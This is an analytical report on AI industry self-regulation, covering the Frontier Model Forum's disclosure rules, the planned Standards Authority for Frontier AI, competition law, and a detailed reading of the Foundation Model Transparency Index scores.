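In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, written for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King argues that effective programmes need impartial checks on members, often by outsiders, as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The evidence that a regulator in the background helps is plausible but comes mostly from INPO. The evidence for outside audits is mixed, since certification changed little in Responsible Care. Expulsion seems to affect who joins, but no one has shown that it improves the members who stay. None of these features leads a company to publish more unless the industry body also requires publication.

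These findings are hard to apply to AI, partly because there are so few companies. The Forum has only six members, whereas King and Lenox had data on well over 100 members and about ten times as many non-members, and still could not settle whether membership slowed improvement.

AI products and the questions people ask about them also change quickly. The chemical studies could follow the same 246 substances for ten years, whereas Wan and colleagues changed most of their questions for the 2025 index.

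There is also no settled measure of the harm that AI models do. Researchers can measure toxic emissions in pounds and weight them by toxicity, but they have no comparable measure for misuse of a model or for a disaster that hasn't happened. They can count what AI developers publish, but they can't yet tell whether developers that publish more are safer. Even for chemicals, King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made every sizeable plant report its emissions, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

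## What AI industry bodies ask their members to disclose

The Frontier Model Forum requires its members to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and to publish their guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks. It asks for much more, but members share the rest privately with the Forum or one another. In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a second body that might require more, though no rules for it seem to be public yet.

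### The Forum's membership rules

When the four founders announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, they promised a charter, an executive board and an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* names six board members, one from each of the six companies, most of whom work on policy or public affairs. The report mentions no advisory board.

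The Forum is also small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members had supplied all of the 2025 revenue equally, each would have paid $500,000. It would be hard to inspect six frontier developers properly on $3 million a year. In late 2023, the four founders and several philanthropists set up a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research.

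The Frontier Model Forum groups its membership criteria under capability, safety record and willingness to contribute. The table separates what a company must publish from what it only has to show or promise the Forum.

| What a member must do | Who has to see it |
|---|---|
| Show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale | The Forum |
| Acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society | The public |
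| Disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks | The public |
| Show that it reviews the safety of models throughout their life, and that a review can delay or stop a release | The Forum |
| Show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties | The Forum |
| Take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and fund its work for at least three years | The Forum |

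Neither the criteria nor the annual report mentions regular public reporting, outside audits or grounds for expelling a member. The duty to disclose publicly covers guidelines but not results, so a company could meet it with a safety framework and never publish a system card. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report in April 2025 and was still a member in June 2026. Nothing in the criteria suggests that the release broke a rule.

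It isn't clear how strictly the Forum applies even the rule on guidelines. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 but didn't publish their safety frameworks until February 2025, so the Forum seems to have accepted something less at first. In the week they joined, both companies also promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would publish a framework by the next summit, which took place in February 2025. Forum membership may have pushed them to write the frameworks, but the promise to governments probably explains the timing better because it had a deadline.

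Club theory would predict that rules like these have little effect, because the Forum doesn't appear to check on members after admitting them. Responsible Care didn't check on its members in the 1990s either.

### What members tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum has put more work into sharing information privately. In March 2025, all six members signed an agreement that covers three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

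- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak.
- **Threats** concern people trying to get into a model or tamper with it. A member might pass on the signs of a particular group's attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

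The agreement is deliberately narrow. It concentrates on risks to national security and public safety, so it gives companies no reason to tell rivals what data they trained on or how many customers they have. The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what members could share and to set up legal protections.

Only member firms receive the information. The Forum was originally mandated to set up wider sharing, among companies, governments and others with a stake in AI safety. The February 2026 progress update moved some way towards this with a plan to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum, but those recipients would still be other developers. The public gets the Forum's general guidance and occasional news about the scheme, and the annual report doesn't include the number of warnings members have exchanged.

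Private sharing could reduce what companies publish, because a developer that can warn its rivals directly has less need to do so in public. But some of the earliest sharing started from public documents. The Forum briefed members on jailbreaks that Anthropic had already published and on OpenAI's threat reports, and helped notify researchers at the other firms. Anthropic has also continued to publish since the agreement, and Allison-Hope and Wallace write that its threat reports are meant for other AI developers as well as for governments and cybersecurity teams.

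### Guidance that could make disclosures more alike

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The technical reports are about putting a safety framework into practice. Four, from 2025, cover testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. The fifth, from February 2026, covers advanced cyber risks.

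Companies that follow this guidance will probably use the same vocabulary and answer the same questions in their frameworks. That would make the frameworks easier to compare, at least in form.

It is harder to tell whether the guidance changes members' practices or describes existing ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes its 2024 brief on security as a baseline account of firms' current approaches, and its 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds as a statement of emerging industry consensus. A member whose framework matches the Forum's guidance may well have adopted those practices before the Forum published it.

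One brief from March 2025 sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers: what companies should share with the public, what they should disclose only within trusted networks of experts, and what they should keep private. It restricts the second and third tiers because a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone build a weapon, or draw attention to a method that few people had considered. The brief calls its tiers preliminary. They could lead members' practices to converge, with all members publishing the first tier and withholding the third.

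The Forum has also released a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, which companies currently have no common way to report. One jailbreak might get a model to write a working attack on a bank's network but take an expert weeks to set up, while another might take a minute and yield little more than a textbook would. If a company announces only that it has fixed two jailbreaks, readers can't tell how serious either one was.

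The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a scale for rating jailbreaks that combines scores in four categories. Capability gain and capability scope cover what a jailbreak unlocks, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery cover how easily people can use or find it. With such a scale, a system card could report how many serious jailbreaks testers found, and readers could compare that number with another developer's.

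For now this is only a possibility. The announcement does not commit members to publishing their ratings, and the Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. The Forum is taking public comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026. The announcement quotes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI praising the scale. Meta is the only member not quoted, which may not mean anything.

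Judging by their titles, none of the Forum's briefs and reports is about the sources of training data, the people who label it, energy use or the number of people who use a model. This fits the Forum's purpose of managing severe risks. But it means that a company could follow all of the guidance and stay silent on most of the subjects where Wan and colleagues found the least disclosure, though not on computing power.

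### Google and the compute figure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the trained numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about

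6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Developers have to decide what else to count. If this one used another 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations to refine the model after the main training run, and 0.4 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data with an older model, it could defensibly report 1.8, 2.4 or 2.8 × 10²⁵. Two companies could therefore train identical models, and one could report a total more than 50% higher than the other's. A shared method solves this problem, and in May 2024 the Forum published a brief on measuring training compute.

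A company can endorse a method for calculating a figure without having to publish the figure. In its report for the 2025 index, Google appears to have endorsed the Forum's method, as a founding member, and then declined to disclose the figure. Proprietary-cost theory predicts this, because endorsing the method did Google no harm, whereas publishing the figure might have helped its rivals.

The method may still be useful even if members don't publish their compute totals. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the European Commission. All three totals in the example above exceed that threshold, but for a model half that size, the choice of method would determine whether the total did. Members can therefore converge on how they measure compute, and even on what they tell a regulator, without disclosing anything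 to the public.

Companies outside the Forum withhold this number too. According to Wan and colleagues, several developers disclosed their training compute to the index for the first time in 2024. One of them, AI21 Labs, reported 6 × 10²³ operations but gave no figure a year later, even though it had the third-highest score of the 13 companies. So membership of the Forum can't be the main reason for Google's refusal.

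### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Competing companies have to consider competition law when they agree on anything. In the US, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as automatically illegal and judge most other agreements by their effects. EU law has a similar prohibition but exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers.

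Exchanging information can break antitrust laws if it helps companies avoid competing. In 1921 the US Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who sent one another detailed reports on individual sales, prices and production. Four years later it allowed flooring manufacturers to circulate average costs and details of past sales, partly because they made the statistics available to the public. Publishing information therefore offers some defence, although companies can still collude by announcing future prices publicly.

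Agreeing to withhold information from customers is legally riskier than agreeing to disclose it. A group of dentists in Indiana agreed not to send X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatments were necessary, and in 1986 the Supreme Court upheld a finding that this was illegal. AI developers that jointly decided not to disclose how much compute they use for training could face the same objection, though each company can lawfully make that decision on its own.

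The closest precedent for safety may be a European case about diesel cars. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the scheme. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank that holds the cleaning fluid.

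By analogy, AI developers can probably agree on a format for system cards, a way to measure compute or a scale for jailbreaks. They can probably also warn one another about attacks, since the US competition authorities told companies in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. It would be much riskier to agree on prices or release dates, or to agree that nobody will disclose more than a certain amount. The safest rules set a minimum and let any company disclose more. The Forum's tiers for biological tests come closest to breaching competition law because they also recommend secrecy, but preventing weapons development is a far better reason for secrecy than the dentists had.

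### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body: a US-led organisation that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published their own plans that month. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the government's role in it, according to Constantin (2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

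Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates US brokerage firms. By federal law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA runs a free database, BrokerCheck, where anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record.

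OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed further details, which come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or in early 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

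Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language article based on The Information's report.

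Without government involvement, the plan lacks much of what makes FINRA effective. A brokerage that FINRA expels can't easily stay in business, but an AI developer could leave the Authority and keep selling its models. The companies would also have less protection from competition law. In 1975 the Supreme Court exempted some restrictions by FINRA's predecessor from that law because a federal agency supervised them, and a purely private body could not count on the same treatment. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

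The part of the plan most relevant to disclosure is a set of rules for reporting safety and security incidents. 李 also lists support for outside testing before release, accreditation for auditors, and standards for how developers should fulfil the voluntary promises they have already made. Those standards could help outsiders a good deal when they compare developers. Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as keeping each promise to the White House, and an agreed definition would leave less to dispute.

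None of this requires developers to disclose anything publicly yet. Developers might send their incident reports only to the Authority or to a government agency, and the auditors' findings might stay private, as INPO's ratings of nuclear plants do. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or leave that to the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing.

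The Authority's reach is also uncertain. Its planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but could add them later if their models crossed a capability threshold that the Authority would set. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, supported Amodei's call to slow AI development, but that does not show he supports the Authority.

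Meta and xAI did sign a different promise, the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies agreed to at the end of September 2026. It calls for independent audits and internal controls on what models can do. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it came with no means of enforcement. A committee of each company's board reviews progress reports on the controls, but those reports are internal.

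| Company | Position on the planned Authority | Signed the White House commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Planning it | Yes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg reportedly opposed it, and the planners expected to leave Meta out at first | Yes |
| xAI | None reported | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | None reported | Not among the signatories |

Microsoft's absence from the reports is a little odd, since it founded the Forum with the three companies behind the new plan. Those three companies may have started with the developers whose models are most capable. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

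A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new one. That is a fair warning, but the Authority could do more than the Forum to check what companies say and do. Accredited auditors would give outsiders some assurance that a company's published claims were true, which the Forum's membership rules do not. Hassabis wanted substantial funding, mostly from the industry, to pay for expert staff and large-scale testing. If the companies provide it, the Authority could check its members' work on a scale that the Forum could not afford with its $3 million.

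### Partnership on AI's draft recommendations

Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others founded Partnership on AI in 2016. Unlike the Forum, it also admits civil society groups and academics. Earlier in 2026 it published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports, and in late September it was still asking for feedback. Allison-Hope and Wallace explain the thinking behind the draft, though neither is a neutral observer, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope is a consultant who has it as a client.

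AI industry bodies borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to change a decision by the report's main readers. For an investor, that might include where a company's AI risks are concentrated and which executive is responsible for them.

This approach could produce quite different disclosures from the Forum's. An investor may care more about a lawsuit over training data than about how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, so a materiality standard could lead companies to disclose some facts that the Forum's guidance doesn't cover. Companies could also use it to justify withholding other facts, for example by arguing that the amount of training compute they used would not affect anyone's decision to buy their shares.

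Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report on a regular schedule, covering standard topics and using the same methods each year. Frontier developers mostly publish when they release a model, in a format they choose. A fixed schedule would make it easier to notice when a company stopped disclosing something, as AI21 Labs did with its compute. But these are draft recommendations, and Partnership on AI members can ignore them.

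## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: method and results

Frontier developers don't report on a fixed schedule, so the closest thing to a regular record of their disclosures comes from outsiders. A team led from Stanford University published the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index) in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 to 58 and then fell to 40.69, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies.

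### How the team produces a score

Each indicator is worth one point. The 2025 edition has 34 upstream indicators, which cover the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. Another 30 cover the model itself, its tests and its release, and 36 downstream indicators cover how people use it and how the company polices that use. Every indicator comes with a scoring rule and an example of an answer that would earn the point.

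In April 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to answer the questions for their flagship models. Seven (30%) agreed, down from 74% a year earlier, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team then wrote reports on six companies it considered too important to leave out, using only what those companies had published.

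An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude searched for the same material as the researchers. For each company, it found more information than they did on an average of 13 indicators and less on an average of eight. Without the agent, the researchers would have missed a good deal of published information. The researchers made all the scoring decisions.

Two members of the team independently scored each of the 13 companies on 100 indicators, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Some agreement would be expected by chance. The average score was about 31 before companies replied, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but it leaves room for doubt about differences of two or three points between companies.

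Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. Almost a quarter of the average final score came from the reply stage, which favours companies that can spare the staff for it.

### From question to point

One upstream indicator is about the compute used in a model's final training run. To earn the point, a company must give the number of operations to at least one significant figure and describe how it measured them. IBM's answer appears in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* (CRFM is the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the Index). IBM measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per chip per hour and counted 832,102 chip-hours, which gives

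(6.8 × 10¹⁷) × 832,102 ≈ 5.66 × 10²³ operations.

IBM received the point for disclosing its training compute. The method doesn't require scorers to check such a figure, but an outsider can roughly check this one because IBM also disclosed that the model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 5.76 × 10²³ operations, within 2% of IBM's number. The figure is for Granite 3.0, although the team was scoring Granite 3.3.

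Vague answers earn no points in the index. IBM got the point for disclosing how it acquires training data after naming four methods: using public datasets, crawling the web, licensing data, and generating synthetic data with other models. OpenAI answered that it had trained o3 on publicly available information, information from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. That answer received a zero in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. It leaves open whether OpenAI crawls the web itself and whether it uses synthetic data, but a reader who saw only the zero might assume that OpenAI had published nothing on the subject.

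A company can also earn points by disclosing that it doesn't do something. IBM stated that it doesn't train on its customers' data and that it acquired no new data made by people. These statements earned it five of the 12 points for data acquisition, because questions such as how it pays data workers no longer applied. They are real disclosures, but to earn the same five points, OpenAI, which uses both kinds of data, would have to describe its sources, its notices to users, its instructions to workers, and their pay and conditions.

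### The scores

The table covers the 13 companies in the 2025 edition. The averages in the bottom row also include companies that the team scored only in earlier years.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Main customers | Weights public in 2025? | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Businesses | Yes | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Businesses | No | Company |
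| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Businesses | Yes | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Both | No | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Both | No | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Businesses | No | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Both | No | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Both | Yes | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Consumers | Yes | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Both | Yes | Index team |
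| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Both | No | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Consumers | No | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Both | No | Index team |
| **Average of all companies scored** | **37** | **58** | **40.69** | | | |

Some of the score changes have simple explanations. Amazon's score of 12 in 2023, for example, was for a model still in private preview (Fortune, 2023).

The four items that all 13 companies publish are ones they would probably need to publish anyway. Terms of use help a company defend itself in court, for instance, and developers need a change log when a company updates a model they have built on. Every company except Midjourney, which makes an image generator, also publishes results of capability tests, which double as advertising.

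No company adequately discloses how much of its test material was also in its training data. This matters because a model can score well on a test by memorising the answers. Eight companies earned none of the five points for describing the training data, such as its size or languages. Wan and colleagues blame copyright lawsuits for some of this. Google's stated reason was that attackers could use such details to plant harmful material in the data.

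Only three of the 13 companies, IBM, Writer and Meta, disclose anything about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the local power grid, and zero after counting the clean energy it buys. Google publishes energy and emissions figures for an average prompt in its Gemini apps but not for training, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). Google would get no credit for these figures in the Index because the environmental questions cover only training.

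Companies differ most on upstream resources. IBM earned all 34 points, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Companies with fairly close totals can also score very differently in individual areas. Anthropic earned no points for compute but 80% of those for the safeguards built into its model. DeepSeek earned 44% of the compute points but none for monitoring its model after release.

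Wan and colleagues infer from this variation that transparency depends mostly on how highly a company prioritizes it. They may be right, but companies also differ in how much they could lose by disclosing. IBM's training run used about an eighteenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so rivals at the frontier would learn little from its details. The developers thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it, as proprietary-cost theory would predict. Scores alone can't distinguish a company that values transparency from one that has little to lose by disclosing.

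### Business customers and open weights

Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers averaged 22.5. The gap by weight release is smaller. Developers that release their weights averaged 50, and those that don't averaged 35. Customer type and weight release overlap, so it helps to look at them together.

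| | Mainly business customers | Some or mainly consumer customers |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights public** | 80.5 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 29.7 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta) |
| **Weights not public** | 55.5 (Amazon, Writer) | 28.0 (Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI) |

Among consumer-focused companies, releasing the weights makes almost no difference to the score. The overall gap between open and closed developers depends heavily on IBM. Without IBM, the open developers average 39, only four points above the closed ones, while the remaining business-focused companies still average 59.

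Business customers may ask for more disclosure. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's legal risk, and the bank's lawyers will want to know where the training data came from. IBM evidently thinks disclosure helps sell its models, since IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises IBM's score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the next company.

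Still, there are only four business-focused companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored below Anthropic and Google. The categories are also crude. Wan and colleagues count a company as serving both markets if it has an app on Google's app store and sells developers direct access to its model. That puts Anthropic in the same group as xAI, although Anthropic sells heavily to businesses.

### Who wrote the report

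The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. This is probably because a company can disclose things in its own report that outsiders could not have found, such as how it organises the staff who build the model. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

But the companies that agreed to write reports may already have been more transparent. They included all four business-focused companies. Without those four, the gap shrinks from 29 points to 11, because the other three (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 36.

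Wan and colleagues tested for this selection effect in another way, using six indicators on which a company can earn the point only by making something public, such as its model weights or a change log. The team could find these things without a company's help, so writing its own report should not raise a company's score on them. Companies that wrote their own reports still averaged 4.6 of the six points, compared with 3.5 for the others. All 13 companies have a change log and terms of use, which are two of the six, so the whole difference comes from the other four.

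The earlier editions give a better estimate of how much writing a report raises a company's score, because both used the same 100 indicators. In 2023 the team searched for the information itself, and in 2024 it required companies to submit it. The six companies that appear in all three editions gained 18 points on average between the first two. Newer models and policies explain some of that gain, but companies in the 2024 edition published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Writing the report probably accounts for 10 to 20 of the 29 points, and selection for much of the rest.

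Replying to a draft also helps a company's score. Anthropic didn't write its own report in 2025, but it discussed the team's draft with them at length and scored highest of the six. A low score can therefore partly reflect a company's lack of interest in the Index, and xAI's score of 14 and Google's 41 came from different processes.

### Did transparency decline?

The average fell 17 points, but the questions, the companies and the way the team gathered answers had also changed. Stanford HAI, the institute to which CRFM belongs, presented the fall as a decline in transparency.

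Nine companies were in both editions. Their average fell six points, from about 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the decline came from changes in which companies were included. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which joined in 2025, averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left had averaged about 63.

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and both scores fell. The remaining seven companies lost only two points on average. Five of them scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset those losses.

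Even these comparisons are between scores based on mostly different indicators. Only nine indicators were unchanged in 2025, while 55 were new and 36 were revised. Many of the revisions made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could get credit for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, so the net effect is unknown.

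The nine companies' total scores moved further apart over the year. In 2024 they ranged from 41 (Amazon) to 75 (AI21 Labs), a gap of 34 points. A year later they ranged from 18 (Mistral) to 95 (IBM), a gap of 77 points. IBM and Mistral account for most of the increase, but without them the gap still grew from 34 points to 41.

### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Changes in specific disclosures are better evidence of declining transparency than changes in average scores, because they don't depend on the scoring rules. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. It also stopped disclosing the electricity it used for training, which it had put at 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia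 A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number of chips.

OpenAI also became less open about how it enforces its usage policy. Its GPT-4 system card described automated detection, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The o3 card includes little more than a remark that the model can refuse to make an image if a prompt seems to break the rules.

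These companies released new models without publishing the equivalent information, though none deleted what it had already disclosed about older ones. Mistral's loss partly reflects which model the team scored, since its 2024 flagship had public weights and its 2025 flagship didn't. Mistral still releases the weights of other models. IBM, by contrast, kept disclosing the size of its training data, reporting 2.5 trillion tokens in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) and 12 trillion for the newer Granite.

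Because the scoring is yes-or-no, a company can also give less detail and keep the same score. In 2024 AI21 Labs listed 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPUs. A year later it reported "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia, and its score for the question didn't change.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoided the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 of the 2025 indicators, all about a model's initial training, to 41 releases from 17 model families. ChatGPT scored the releases first, and Islam and Zaman then checked every decision. In ten of the families they could compare each release with the next, which gave 24 comparisons. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

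The decline is real but small. Across the 24 comparisons, later releases lost 38 points and gained 28, a net loss of less than half a point per release. DeepSeek shows the clearest trend, falling from 6 out of 24 for its first three releases to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2026. Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 dropped three disclosures and added three new ones.

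These numbers may overstate the decline. Islam and Zaman scored the documentation available in 2026, so developers had had more time to add to it for older models. They also gave credit for earlier documents only if the developer had stated that those documents still applied, so a company that kept its methods without saying so would appear to have disclosed less. Every model in the study has public weights, so the study can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google became more secretive about their closed models.

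### Limits and interests

The scorers check whether an answer meets the rule, not whether it is true. IBM's compute figure is easy to check against other facts, but most answers aren't. A score also doesn't measure a company's conduct, and a high one is not evidence that its models are safe. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores AI providers on a different set of disclosures, cautions that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

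Every indicator also has equal weight, so a change log counts as much as the results of risk tests. Writer outscored OpenAI 72 to 35 overall, but OpenAI earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% of those for safeguards in the model, while Writer earned 40% of each. Someone who cared mainly about dangerous capabilities would rank OpenAI above Writer.

The Index also doesn't measure whether anyone uses what companies publish. For example, it awards points both for terms of use and for a chart of the company's AI teams. A business choosing a model can act on the terms, but it is harder to name anyone who would act on the chart.

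The Index team may also be influencing what it measures. In 2025 it gave companies an example answer for every question for the first time, and their answers became more alike in format. IBM copied the format of the examples almost throughout. The similar format makes companies easier to compare, but some of the similarity comes from the Index.

Several of the researchers declare ties to the industry. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and Rishi Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Bommasani helped write the EU's Code of Practice. Percy Liang co-founded the AI company Together AI and consulted for Microsoft until 2023, Sayash Kapoor once worked at Meta, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google.

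Their research centre also has partnerships with Google and IBM. The IBM partnership looks awkward because IBM has the highest score in the Index's history, but Wan and colleagues state that it did not affect the results. Readers can check the scoring themselves, because the team publishes IBM's answers next to the scoring rules and the reason for each point.

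## How similar Frontier Model Forum members are in the Index

The five Forum members in the 2025 Index scored 46 (Anthropic), 41 (Google), 39 (Amazon), 35 (OpenAI) and 31 (Meta). The other eight companies ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues describe the members' disclosures as remarkably similar, which is true of their total scores but less true of the facts they publish. There is little sign that the Forum caused the similarity.

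Wan and colleagues published the scores and a matching coefficient for every pair of companies. The group averages, standard deviations, corrections for chance and other calculations below are this reference's own, based on their data, unless credited to them.

One passage of the Index's paper gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28. Those numbers probably come from an earlier draft, because the 13 scores average 40.69, as the paper reports, only if Anthropic has 46 and Meta 31. The same passage ranks Meta eighth, but the Index's website gives DeepSeek 32 points, which puts Meta ninth.

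### Members and non-members

Forum members look slightly less transparent than non-members by mean score (38.4 points versus 42.1), but more transparent by median (39 versus 29).

The average and the median give different results because the non-members fall into two groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, while the other five (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21. The three high scores raise the non-members' average but have little effect on their median. Non-members have a higher average than members only because of IBM, without which their average falls to 34.6. Members score higher in 24 of the 40 possible pairings of a member with a non-member, which is close to an even split.

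The three high-scoring non-members wrote their own reports, and the Index team wrote the reports for the other five.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| **Company wrote the report** | 36.5 (Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | 77.7 (AI21 Labs, IBM, Writer) |
| **Index team wrote the report** | 46 (Anthropic) | 20.8 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI) |

Among companies that wrote their own reports, members scored less than half as much as non-members. Among companies that did not, the only member scored more than twice as much as the non-members. Comparing all members with all non-members hides both gaps.

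Wan and colleagues note that members do considerably worse than non-members on upstream questions and slightly better on downstream ones, and they link this pattern to company size. That link is less convincing when the non-members are split into two groups. The table shows the share of available points each group earned on nine subjects.

| Subject | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | Five Forum members | Other five companies |
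|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquires data | 83% | 23% | 7% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 47% | 4% | 8% |
| Computing power | 74% | 9% | 13% |
| Basic facts about the model | 83% | 20% | 30% |
| Risks | 67% | 40% | 4% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 60% | 52% | 8% |
| Monitoring after release | 86% | 51% | 9% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 83% | 80% | 45% |
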